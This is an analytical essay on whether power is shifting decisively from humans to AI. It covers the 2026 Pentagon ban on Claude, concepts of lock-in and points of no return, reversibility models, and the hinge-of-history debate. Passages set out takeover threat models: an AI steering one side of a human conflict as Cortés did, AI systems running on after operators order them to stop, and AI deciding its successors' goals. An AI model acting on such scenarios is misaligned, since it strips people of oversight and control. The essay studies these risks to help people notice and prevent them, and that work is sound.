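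Looking after people might also become very cheap. If AI made an economy ten times larger, benefits that cost 10% of output today would cost 1%, so funding them would require little goodwill. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likewise expects fast growth to provide the tax base for long-term income support. Drago and Laine reply that countries and companies will be competing to attract capital just then and will not want to tax it. That could delay redistribution, but voters who still have power might not accept the delay.

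The condition for the curse has not been met. OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of the company's research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Drago and Laine themselves list obstacles, including regulation, unions, high costs and tasks where success is hard to judge, and they think robotics is further off than AI that does office work. They quote a guess by Matthew Barnett, who has written on AI and wages, that wages have roughly a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045 and a two-in-three chance before 2125. Even on this gloomy forecast, people would probably keep some bargaining power from their work for another two decades.

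In this story, almost all the power goes to the people who own AI. It starts to move to AI itself at the top of the company, where Drago and Laine speculate that some boards will replace their chief executives with AI systems that know everything happening in the business. The board can still dismiss such a system as long as someone else is able to run the company. Researchers call the wider version of this process gradual disempowerment, and it can happen without anyone deciding to give up control.

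### The Pentagon removes Claude

In 2026 the US military and Anthropic fought over who decides what Claude may do. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract, and its models were the first from any frontier AI company to run on the government's classified networks. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, demanded the right to "all lawful use", but Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

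On February 27, Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared the company's models a supply chain risk. His department then ordered all Anthropic products off its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

Anthropic held the power to refuse an officer's request, because it had trained the restrictions into Claude and could have trained them out again, though an officer whose request Claude turned down might have felt that a machine had overruled him. The Pentagon couldn't retrain Claude, but it could stop using it, and it chose to, although this meant months of work for itself and its contractors. Two groups of people were struggling over who would command an AI system, and the system itself gained nothing.

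The courts overruled the Pentagon only in part. On August 27, a federal court in California set aside the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under one law, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under another law, which covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. Two of its three judges held that training Claude to refuse tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives were. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the ruling applies to Defense Department work and does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government.

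The outcome exposes a weakness in one proposed defense against coups. Davidson and colleagues mention technically enforced terms of service, meaning limits that a developer builds into the system, as a safeguard that a leader can't remove alone. Anthropic's restrictions were of this kind, and the Pentagon dropped Claude because it couldn't remove them. Such limits restrain a government only if it can't do without the supplier, or if every other capable supplier insists on the same ones. If the Pentagon gives Claude's work to a rival model with fewer restrictions, its commanders will gain freedom of action, and the military will depend on AI as much as before.

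The Pentagon had a reasonable argument too. If an AI company decides which lawful operations the military may carry out, voters can't remove its management as they can remove a government. Amodei, who was a party to the dispute, accepts part of this argument, writing that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. One of his proposals is to give a court or legal panel an "off switch" for fully autonomous weapons. Then neither the commander nor the supplier would have sole control, and a plotter would need the cooperation of at least one more group.

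### A trillion-dollar company

Anthropic kept growing after it lost the Pentagon as a customer. Its initial public offering in November valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion, more than JPMorgan Chase, Visa or Walmart, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Its value briefly passed $2 trillion on November 19, the first day of trading. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts its value at about $1.3 trillion at the close, or $1.8 trillion including shares the company may still have to issue.

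These figures are a poor measure of power. Market value is what investors think a company is worth, and the company can't spend it. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The American Conservative's *Anthropic Completes Biggest IPO in History* (2026), and Walmart takes in many times as much. The share sales, including private ones to other companies, raised more than $100 billion. This cash matters more, because it can pay for chips, researchers and lobbyists. It gives Anthropic more "power to", meaning a wider range of things it could do next.

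Money also makes it easier to refuse a powerful customer. The whole Pentagon contract was worth about 0.6% of those nine months' revenue. The ban may have cost Anthropic more than the contract was worth, since it also affects contractors, but revenue was still about 13 times what it had been a year earlier. The government could decide what ran on its own networks but could not make Anthropic drop its restrictions.

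Many others can still overrule Anthropic. Its seven founders own only about 10% of it, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), although share ownership alone doesn't determine who controls the votes. Nvidia, TSMC, Google and Microsoft, which make chips or run data centers, bought shares privately, and an AI company can't run its models without chips. Amodei himself warns of companies that take on the character of states, and gives the example of the East India Company, which had an army and ruled much of India. Anthropic, by contrast, depends on other companies' hardware and is subject to the laws of a government that has already banned it from the Pentagon.

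Anthropic also still controls its models. Scripps News reports that after the listing, the company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved early training of the next one from November to January. Amodei wrote that such setbacks had caused "costly delays". Anthropic's shareholders bore much of that cost. But withdrawing a model that customers rely on every day would be much harder than delaying one that no customer uses yet. The Pentagon, a single customer, allowed itself 180 days to stop using Claude.

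## What would make a shift decisive

A decisive shift of power is one that the losing side can no longer realistically reverse, whereas the Pentagon clearly expected to manage without Claude. Writers on AI have three terms for something like this, and political scientists have another for the short periods in which such shifts can begin. People use these terms loosely, but each describes a different situation, and evidence that one applies may have no bearing on whether the others do.

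### Four terms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He considers a machine that becomes far more intelligent than people some months before any rival machine does. It might use those months to block its rivals and set up a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

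A country or an AI system could have this advantage without ever using it. What it takes to gain the advantage changes over time. According to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Nuclear weapons are one reason. A country with much better AI than any rival might win any conventional war but, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, could still face a "second strike", a nuclear retaliation launched after an enemy's attack. The leading country would have to be able to prevent that too.

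World domination is a very demanding standard. An AI system that destroyed both humanity and itself would not meet it, because it would not survive to dominate anything. People could also permanently lose power to many separate AI systems, none of which could conquer a country on its own.

The "point of no return" is about timing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, defines it as the day when people working to reduce the risks from AI can no longer reduce them much. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, gives three examples, and AI doesn't rule anybody in any of them:

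- A developer keeps a superhuman system isolated because nobody knows how to align it, but competitors are about to build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them not to.
- Fairly limited AI systems earn so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow development down.
- AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that governments no longer take the risk seriously.

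In each case, an actual takeover might be years away, but it would already be too late to prevent it.

Kokotajlo's definition depends on what one small group can do. In a variant of his last example, that group loses its influence because it falls apart or gets worse at finding the truth. Other people could still act, so humanity would not have passed a point of no return. The test for the balance between humans and AI is whether anybody at all could still prevent a lasting loss of control.

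*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) says that a feature of the world locks in at a certain time if its long-run fate was quite uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Uncertainty here refers to the odds that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilizations like ours. Human extinction is a lock-in on this definition. So is a democracy becoming almost certain to last for millions of years, so lock-in can be good and doesn't require anybody to lose power.

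The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in differently, as the point when key aspects of a civilization's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues ask for whom change must be almost impossible. If people build AI guardians for a constitution and design them never to want to amend it, the guardians could amend it at any time but never will. Ord's definition leaves unclear whether this constitution is locked in, whereas under Finnveden and colleagues' definition it is. They admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision that nobody can revisit from the settled view of a society that has thought carefully and remains open to argument.

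*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect a particular outcome than they were before or will be later. "Short" is relative to what follows, so a decade could be a critical juncture for something that happens a century later, but not for something that happens the next year. The outcome also has to be specified, because the same crisis might be a critical juncture for a country's political parties but leave its courts unchanged.

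A period still counts as decisive if people had a real chance to transform an institution but ended up restoring it. Capoccia has studied European democracies between the world wars where leaders' decisions helped prevent a collapse. A historian who looked only at the democracies that fell would miss those decisions.

Capoccia and Kelemen also emphasize that powerful people usually make the choices that matter. For example, Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread the practice across much of Europe, although economists sometimes explain such conventions as the result of many small accidents that tip drivers toward one side. If there is a critical juncture for AI, a few governments and company heads may similarly have far more say in it than the millions of people who use the products.

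The city that gave its electricity grid to an AI system shows how the terms differ. Suppose the council spends a year debating whether to scrap the manual controls. That year is a critical juncture for the grid, even if the council keeps the controls. If it scraps them, the point of no return might come eight years later, when the last engineer who could have trained a successor dies. By then a well-informed observer would expect an AI system to be running the grid in 50 years, so the arrangement has locked in. But the grid system never had a decisive strategic advantage, because it could never have taken over the world.

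### Why reversibility matters more than speed

How fast power moves matters less in the long run than whether any of it comes back. Here is an invented and very simplified illustration. Take all the functions that people perform today, such as approving loans, dispatching vans and running power grids. Each year AI takes over a share *a* of the functions that people still hold, and people take back a share *b* of the functions that AI holds. If AI holds a share *x* of all functions this year, then next year it holds

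x + a(1 − x) − bx

AI's share stops changing when the gains and losses are equal, so that a(1 − x) = bx. Solving for *x* gives the long-run share:

x = a/(a + b)

| AI takes over each year (*a*) | People take back each year (*b*) | AI's share after 10 years | After 50 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 63% | 91% | 91% |
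| 10% | 0% | 65% | 99% | 100% |
| 1% | 0% | 10% | 39% | 100% |

In the top row, AI takes half of everything in a single year, which would feel like a revolution, but its share never grows beyond that. In the bottom row, AI ends up with everything, though its share never grows by more than one percentage point in a year. It passes half only in the 69th year, when most of the people who saw the process start are dead.

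The two rows where AI takes over 10% a year and people take back little or nothing look almost the same at first. After ten years, AI holds 63% of functions if people take back a little and 65% if they take back nothing. But in the first case people keep 9% of functions indefinitely, and in the second they eventually keep none. So we can learn little about whether a shift is decisive from figures on how quickly companies and governments adopt AI, though these are fairly easy to collect. We would learn much more from figures on how often they take work back from AI, which are rarer.

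The illustration leaves out a lot. It counts every function equally, although commanding an army matters more than approving thousands of loans. It also treats *b* as fixed, but a very fast handover might reduce *b* by leaving no time to train people to take over again. Speed therefore matters too, mainly because it affects whether people can recover.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar distinction with two quantities. H_agency is how much influence people have at a given moment, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). Q_agency is the probability that people avoid permanently losing their influence, given that a specified dangerous process is under way. People have influence in this sense if they can, through suitable institutions, set important goals, challenge decisions and revise the rules under which AI operates, even if they don't supervise every decision.

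Current influence and the chance of avoiding permanent loss can easily differ. A country under foreign occupation has little influence over its own affairs, but if its allies are about to liberate it, its chance of avoiding permanent loss is high. The city is in the opposite position in the year before its last engineer dies. If it still has the manual controls, it can overrule the grid system whenever it likes, but if nobody is training a successor, it will probably lose that ability for good. Yoshua Bengio was talking about current influence when he said that humanity is "losing control". The newsletter writer thezvi, who thinks humanity could pass a point of no return in 2027, was talking about the chance of avoiding permanent loss.

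Sienicki and Sienicki warn that neither quantity can establish that a permanent loss has already happened. A low Q_agency is only a forecast, and a society that has failed to recover by a certain date might still recover later. Anyone who claims permanence has to explain why recovery would remain out of reach. The two quantities help keep an argument clear, but they don't measure anything yet, because Sienicki and Sienicki propose no calibrated scale for influence and estimate no probabilities. Two people who have different dangerous processes in mind would also get values of Q_agency that can't be compared.

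### Could a loss last forever?

A value of zero for *b* looks implausible over centuries, because no regime has ever lasted forever. Finnveden and colleagues reply that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, could remove the main reasons why regimes fall:

- Other states invade them. A world government would have no foreign enemies.
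- Leaders die and their successors want something else. AI systems need not age, and an institution could keep copies of them in many places.
- New technologies and ideas favor new values. A ruler with overwhelming power could survive such changes or stop them.
- Soldiers and officials rebel or stand aside. AI systems that shared the regime's goals would do neither.

The regime would also need to remember exactly what it was set up to do. Copying solves most of that problem. Suppose each copy of a digital record independently has a 1% chance of an error in a particular place. If the institution keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the majority is wrong with probability

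3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. With five copies, the probability falls to about 0.001%.

Keeping AI systems faithful to those instructions is harder, because they would have to keep learning about a changing world, and learning might change their values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking a fresh copy of the original system for important decisions, or having many systems with slightly different experiences vote. They think such methods would more likely than not be enough, but say they can't rule out every source of drift. The methods also depend on solving alignment first, which nobody has done. If people keep building more capable systems without solving it, Finnveden and colleagues think the result could be permanent rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to normal.

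They argue only that extreme stability is feasible, and say little about how likely it is. They do point out that if society has some fixed chance of entering a permanently stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a chance of 0.1% a year, the probability passes 50% after 693 years. But the chance need not stay fixed, since people who understood the danger could work to reduce it.

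In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this century matters unusually much, and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but it describes a world with technology that doesn't exist yet, so it gives us no reason to think that anything has locked in so far. A shift that lasted a few centuries, rather than millions of years, would still be decisive for the people who lost power if they had no realistic way to regain it.

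### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Americans seriously discussed what to do with this monopoly, and one option was to build up the arsenal and threaten to use it. In theory, this could have made the United States an unchallengeable world government.

It is unclear whether the US had a decisive strategic advantage. In an online discussion, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, one participant thinks it probably did, and that it could have stopped the Soviet Union from developing its own bomb, but adds that somebody who knows the history better should judge. There is good reason to doubt it, because the US had only a few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had just survived a German invasion that cost it vast territory and much of its army.

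Another participant suggests that the US held back because killing millions of people without the excuse of self-defense would have been politically unacceptable. If so, whether an advantage is decisive depends partly on its holder's values. A government with fewer scruples might have gained more from the same few bombs. This is a reason to be careful when we judge an AI system's power by what a human government would do with the same resources.

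The opportunity was brief in any case. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the participant who mentions political limits puts the Soviet arsenal at 300 to 400 warheads by 1953. That number is probably too high, but even a much smaller arsenal would have made an American attack very dangerous, especially for Western Europe.

The American nuclear monopoly was not a decisive shift, because the Soviet Union reversed it within four years. That period may still have been a critical juncture. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The plan failed and an arms race followed. Under Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, that failure doesn't rule out a critical juncture, as long as the decision could have gone the other way. But Stalin might not have accepted foreign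 inspectors on any terms, in which case the choice was less open than it looked.

An AI company or a country with a big lead could lose it just as fast. The main reason to expect otherwise is that AI might help the leader build better AI, while an atomic bomb doesn't help its owner design the next one.

### The Spanish conquests

The Aztec and Inca empires did not get their power back. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses their defeat to argue against what he considers a simplistic view, that one party can take over the world only if it becomes stronger than everybody else combined.

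Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico after landing in 1519 with about a thousandth as many soldiers as the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Francisco Pizarro conquered the Incas in a similar way some years later. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo attributes these victories partly to better technology, but he doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons and training could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Europeans also had much more experience of this kind of campaign, and knew when they could break a promise and whom they could turn against each other.

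Kokotajlo infers that an AI system might not need astonishing new weapons or a large share of the world's resources to take over. It could advise one side in a human conflict. By the time that side had won, the AI might be in charge, and it could use the people who obeyed it to put down those who didn't.

One objection is that Cortés's force wasn't small, since native allies made up about 98% of his army by Kokotajlo's own account. Many of them had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, so the war was partly a regional revolt that the Spaniards joined and exploited. The Spanish sources are also biased. Gardiner writes in *The Aztec Empire* that they recast an exploitative conquest as a just war and portray the native population as childlike, so we should be wary of stories in which a few clever Spaniards outwit everyone.

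This objection is right about Mexico, but the comparison with AI remains almost as worrying. The allies were strong enough to defeat the Aztecs and still ended up under Spanish rule. People who used AI systems to beat their rivals might make the same mistake.

A second objection, argued by historians such as Alfred Crosby, is that disease did much to defeat the people the Europeans conquered, who had no immunity to the smallpox, measles, influenza and typhus the Europeans brought. Kokotajlo replies that an empire that loses 90% of its people might lose about 90% of its strength. Odds of 1,000 to 1 against the Spaniards would then become 100 to 1, and they would still have beaten a far stronger opponent. His critics answer that a society that has lost nine in ten of its people can hardly function, so its strength would fall by far more than 90%.

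The critics seem right about how societies work, since an army with no commanders, porters or food can do very little. But most of the population loss in Mexico came in the decades after Tenochtitlan fell. The first smallpox epidemic struck during the war and badly weakened the city, but it killed far fewer than 90% of the people. Kokotajlo also points out that disease didn't help Afonso, but Afonso conquered ports rather than an inland empire, and Portuguese ships gave him an advantage that Cortés didn't have on land.

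Kokotajlo says that reading several histories did not change his overall opinion. His cases refute the claim that a takeover always requires overwhelming strength at the start, but they are weak evidence of how often a small force succeeds. All three conquerors came from the same part of Europe within a few decades, and Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow, so the cases are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. In Japan, by contrast, American warships arrived in 1853 with far better weapons, but the country rearmed in time to stay independent.

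If the Spaniards had a decisive strategic advantage in 1519, counting their soldiers would not have revealed it, because most of the army that eventually won had not yet joined them. The Aztecs' point of no return is just as hard to find. In the summer of 1520, they drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses, and the city's people could reasonably have thought the danger was over. Smallpox arrived that autumn, and the city fell in August 1521.

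### Why people may notice too late

A point of no return depends on what people could still do if they tried, and often they don't try, so the city might not discover for decades that it could no longer overrule the grid system. The effects can also come much later. Kokotajlo quotes Ord's comparison with climate change, where we might pass a point of no return well before the worst damage arrives.

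There may also be very little to see as it happens. Suppose that in the earlier illustration, taking functions back becomes harder as people hold fewer of them. To take one back, people need experts who can do the work and officials with the authority to order the change, and both become scarcer in proportion to the share of functions that people hold. Instead of *b*, the share of AI-held functions that returns each year is then b(1 − x)². Let *b* be 10% and *a* be 1.6%. Unless AI already holds everything, its gains and losses are equal when

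x(1 − x) = a/b = 0.16

which is true when AI's share is 20% and again when it is 80%. If its share is anywhere below 80%, it drifts toward 20%. If it is above 80%, it drifts toward 100%. So 80% is the point of no return.

Now suppose a rush of adoption ends with AI's share at 82%. Ten years later, it is about 82.2%. If the rush had ended at 78%, the share would be about 77.7% after ten years. No real survey could detect either change, yet people eventually lose all functions in the first case and recover most of them in the second. Gains and losses nearly cancel out close to the point of no return, so a society that has just passed it may look unusually stable. The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens near any threshold of this kind.

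A decisive shift may not involve a dramatic moment. Capoccia and Kelemen distinguish a critical juncture from a tipping point, where a slowly accumulating cause crosses a threshold. If the shift is a tipping point, no particular year offers a special chance to choose differently. Kokotajlo allows that people might lose control gradually over several years, and even that the loss might have begun years ago.

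The idea that a point of no return can be invisible is easy to abuse, because somebody can always say that we have already passed one, and a calm year can't refute them. Anyone who makes this claim should have to explain what stops people from taking power back, and point to somebody who tried and failed.

### Signs of a decisive shift to AI

Benchmark scores and market values are poor guides to who holds power, and economic growth is not much better. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI could take over before growth speeds up, so ordinary growth does not prove that people are safe. Fast growth would not prove a takeover either, because an economy could boom while people remained in charge.

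The best evidence would come from attempts to take power back. It has to show that the power went to AI systems and not to their owners or suppliers, and a failure at one company would only be an accident, however serious. A decisive shift in the balance between humans and AI would involve several of the following signs, either in many countries or in systems that whole societies can't do without:

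- Operators order an AI system to stop, use every technical and legal means they have, and weeks later it is still running.
- AI systems control money, computers or weapons that no person, company or government can take away from them.
- Institutions that want to take important work back from AI try and repeatedly give up, even after serious failures and when they can afford the cost.
- Nobody, including the supplier, can retrain an essential system, and there are no trained people or rival systems to replace it.
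- AI systems decide what goals their successors will have, and people who object can't change the decision.
- Governments agree to restrict AI and fail because of what the AI systems do, rather than because companies or other countries refuse to cooperate.

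## Whether the present is a pivotal time in history

A period can be pivotal without any of these signs, since people may face momentous choices while they still hold all their power. Philosophers were arguing about whether we live in such a time decades before anyone built a frontier model.

The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the Oxford moral philosopher Derek Parfit. In 1984 he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". William MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, collects these remarks and notes that Parfit never argued for them in print. Parfit came closest in a 2015 talk, where he said it was fairly likely that there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe, so if people destroyed themselves, they would also prevent a civilization that might have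 spread through the galaxy and lasted billions of years. He expected the danger to fall once people had settled other planets.

MacAskill describes two views that could support Parfit's claim. According to the "time of perils" view, a term from the astronomer Carl Sagan, people have gained the power to destroy themselves before gaining the wisdom to handle it, and the risk will fall if they survive the next few centuries. According to the "value lock-in" view, some generation will invent a technology that lets it make its own values last indefinitely. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the dangers of AI, expect that technology to be AI that is more intelligent than people. AI is also central to many versions of the time of perils view. Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that humanity had about a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe this century, and he attributed almost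 two-thirds of that risk to misaligned AI.

### Important, influential or only unusual

People who call the present pivotal may mean that this century is important, influential, or unusual. A century is important if much of what determines the long-run future happens in it. It is influential if one person's effort, or one dollar, can make an unusually large difference to that future. It is unusual if it differs from other centuries in some way, whether or not the difference has any lasting effect.

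MacAskill focuses on influence, which he defines as how much expected good someone can do at a given time by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. In an earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he gives an example of how influence differs from importance. The 20th century may have been more important than the 17th, but the 17th had only about a fifth as many people, so one person could have had a larger effect then.

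Under this definition, influence also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer might have had an opportunity to shape the whole human future, but if he had no way of finding out about it, he had very little influence. But a person doesn't have to use an opportunity for it to count. Somebody in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do, and could have talked him out of entering politics, would have been highly influential even if they never tried.

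MacAskill chose this definition because he wanted to know whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or save it. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so saving looks better unless the present offers much better opportunities than later centuries will. He therefore tests the very strong claim that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live, but a time can be pivotal without meeting that standard.

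### Starting from one in a million

MacAskill says that before we look at any evidence about this century, we should estimate its chance of being the most influential by reasoning as if we were random members of the whole human population, past and future. If civilization lasts for a million centuries, that chance is one in a million. Similarly, Scotland has 5.4 million people, so someone who knows nothing else about a Scot should give him a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the country's 100 funniest people.

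Evidence can raise that probability. Bayes' rule says how much:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if it is false)

Before we consider the evidence, the odds that the claim is true are 1 to 999,999. To reach even odds, we need evidence that is 999,999 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill compares this with a medical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance, which provides a factor of about 3. Statisticians conventionally call a factor of 100 "decisive", but here it would only raise the probability to about one in 10,000.

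MacAskill also thinks the claim is suspicious, not just unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, yet nobody doubts the shuffle when the order looks random. If the cards come out in perfect order, the better explanation is that nobody shuffled them. He argues that people who conclude they live at the hinge of history should likewise first suspect their own reasoning.

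Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that this is not the claim Parfit made. In MacAskill's version, we are extremely influential *and* an enormous number of people will come after us. For Parfit, it is uncertain whether those people will ever exist. Anyone who knew that MacAskill's version was true would have no reason to worry about extinction, because it entails that humanity survives.

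Dropping the guarantee changes the arithmetic. Let *N* be the number of centuries still to come, including this one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this is the last century and a 90% chance that *N* is a million. The average of *N* is about 900,000, so it is tempting to put the prior at one in 900,000. But the correct prior is the average of 1/*N*:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.1

The prior probability that this century is the most influential of those that remain is about 10%, because it would automatically be the most influential if it were the last. Mogensen counts people rather than centuries, and finds that if there is a 10% chance that this generation is the last, the prior is at least ten trillion times as high as the figure MacAskill gives for a future of a trillion trillion people.

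MacAskill knew about this problem. In a correction to his post in 2020, he explained that he meant to discuss only the combined claim, because both the time-of-perils view and the lock-in view imply that it is probably true if people act wisely this century. That is a fair reply to somebody who is confident of a vast future, but not to somebody who says only that the future might be vast and that people could lose it now.

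### A prior that favors early centuries

Ord, replying in the discussion under the post, gives another argument against the prior. Some events, such as humanity dying out or locking in its values forever, can happen only once. An early century is therefore more likely to contain such an event than a late one, because the event may already have happened before the late one begins.

The simplest way to put numbers on this is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event with an unknown, constant chance per period has failed to happen in *n* periods, the rule gives a probability of

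1/(n + 2)

that it happens in the next one. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century would be one in 2,002. Ord thinks we should count people rather than years. By his estimate about a twentieth of everybody who has ever lived is alive now, which makes the next century more like a twentieth of human history than a two-thousandth. That gives a prior of about one in 20, or one in 40 with a variant of the rule that he prefers.

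| Starting assumption | Prior | Factor needed for even odds | Probability after a factor of 3 | After a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of a million centuries, equally likely | 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 0.0003% | 0.01% |
| One-off event, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 | 2,001 | 0.15% | 4.8% |
| One-off event, counting people, Ord's variant | 1 in 40 | 39 | 7% | 72% |
| One-off event, counting people | 1 in 20 | 19 | 14% | 84% |

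So the evidence needed to reach even odds falls from a factor of a million to a factor of 19. The same evidence could leave one person at 0.01% and another at 84%, even if they disagree only about the starting probability.

The rows describe slightly different claims, as MacAskill pointed out. Ord's figures are for a one-off event this century. A lock-in could happen this century without anyone being able to influence it, which would make the century important but not influential. MacAskill also gave an example where Laplace's rule goes badly wrong. Under the rule, the first person would have to give himself a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if he knew that billions would follow. Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from coming later, whereas extinction prevents a later extinction.

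That answer seems right, but Ord's prior has another problem. It implies that the event should have happened long ago. Counting in centuries, it gives humanity only a one in 2,001 chance of getting this far without the event, and Ord conceded that this counts against the prior. Counting people instead raises the chance to roughly one in 21. This makes the problem much milder, but it still suggests that the true risk per period has been lower than the prior assumes.

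Another participant objected that Ord's prior makes the present likely to be decisive mostly if humanity has a short future, and that if the future is long, the chance that we are at its most influential point is still tiny. Ord replied that a future ten times larger is about ten times less likely but also has ten times as much in it, so large futures still count fully in the total at stake. The reply is mathematically correct, but it relies on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous values, and MacAskill lists how to do that among the moral questions that nobody has a good theory for.

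MacAskill and Ord ended the exchange closer than their priors suggest. MacAskill agreed that early centuries deserve extra weight, though less than Ord gives them. After allowing for several ways the present is unusual, his estimate was between 0.1% and 1%, which he described as made up and unstable.

The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because a century can be pivotal without being the most influential of all. If we ask only whether this century is among the most influential 1%, the prior is one in 100 however long civilization lasts, and evidence favoring the claim by a factor of 99 is enough for even odds. MacAskill replies that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view of AI implies the stronger claim that this century is the most influential, so people who give up that claim must also give up their view. He adds that donors should still save their money if a later century will be even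 more influential. Both points are sound, but a government deciding whether to restrict AI doesn't need to know whether a century tens of thousands of years from now will matter more.

### Growth that cannot last

The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. MacAskill, following the economist Robin Hanson, calculates that growth of only 2% a year for 10,000 years would make it about 10^86 times as large. That is 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Nobody has a believable explanation of how one atom could support that much output, even though output can grow without using more material. The US economy, for example, grew by about half over 20 years without using more energy.

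Growth at anything like the present rate can therefore continue for at most about 100 centuries out of a possible million. That makes the present unusual, but showing that it is also influential requires a reason why fast growth should increase influence. MacAskill suggests that if the long-run future depends on how people handle a few critical technologies, they are most likely to encounter those technologies while they are inventing things quickly.

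Suppose there is a 50% chance that the most influential century falls in the period of fast growth. If that period lasts 100 centuries, each has a 0.5% chance on average, and evidence that ours is the most influential would have to favor that claim by a factor of 199 to bring it to even odds. If the period lasts only ten centuries, each has a 5% chance, the same as Ord's more generous figure. The starting probability therefore depends heavily on the length of the period, and the calculation about atoms gives only a very loose upper limit on that length.

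MacAskill calls this the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential, but he thinks it falls well short because it gives no reason to single out this century over the next one, or over one a thousand years away. He adds that rapid change makes long-term plans harder to carry out, since nobody can predict which technologies will upset them. He also noted that growth in the richest countries was already slowing, so the period of fast growth might end quietly.

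Holden Karnofsky used the same limit in his 2021 series on the "most important century". He argued that growth has to speed up, slow down or collapse before very long, so it would be strange to expect thousands more years like the last hundred. He thought AI could speed up growth by automating scientific research, and estimated about a two in three chance that AI would be capable of change on that scale by 2100.

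His case needs more than this. The new world would have to be stable enough to last, which he considers a weak point, and people's choices beforehand would have to affect what it is like. If one gives stability a 30% chance and influence a 50% chance, both of which are invented figures, then

2/3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.1

The result is 10%, which is 100,000 times MacAskill's prior of one in a million. Informal arguments about the future can easily be wrong, and MacAskill doubts that they can justify such a large increase. But someone who rejects the 10% because of the prior should be able to say which of the three figures is too high. If each figure were a tenth as large, the result would be one in 10,000, still 100 times the prior.

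### MacAskill's later view

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to speed up research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. During those years, people would face many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, on issues such as new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorships, the ownership of resources in space and the rights of digital minds. They also argue that people can't leave all of these problems for future AI systems to solve, and should start preparing now.

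This is a big change of emphasis, though not a retraction, since the earlier essay's practical conclusion was that altruists should generally invest for later. The 2025 paper describes what would follow if AI sped up research, and it doesn't calculate whether this century is more influential than a million others. It also builds on the argument from growth, which MacAskill had already called the strongest. If people go through a century's worth of inventions in a few years, they are much more likely to meet a critical technology in that time than in the same number of ordinary years.

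In 2020 he gave most weight to the many centuries still to come, and in 2025 to the possibility that AI could speed up its own development within decades. A reader who accepts this mechanism has good reason to think the present is pivotal, even if the prior probability is low. Recent evidence is needed to judge whether AI is in fact speeding up its own development.

### Whether the stakes are exceptional

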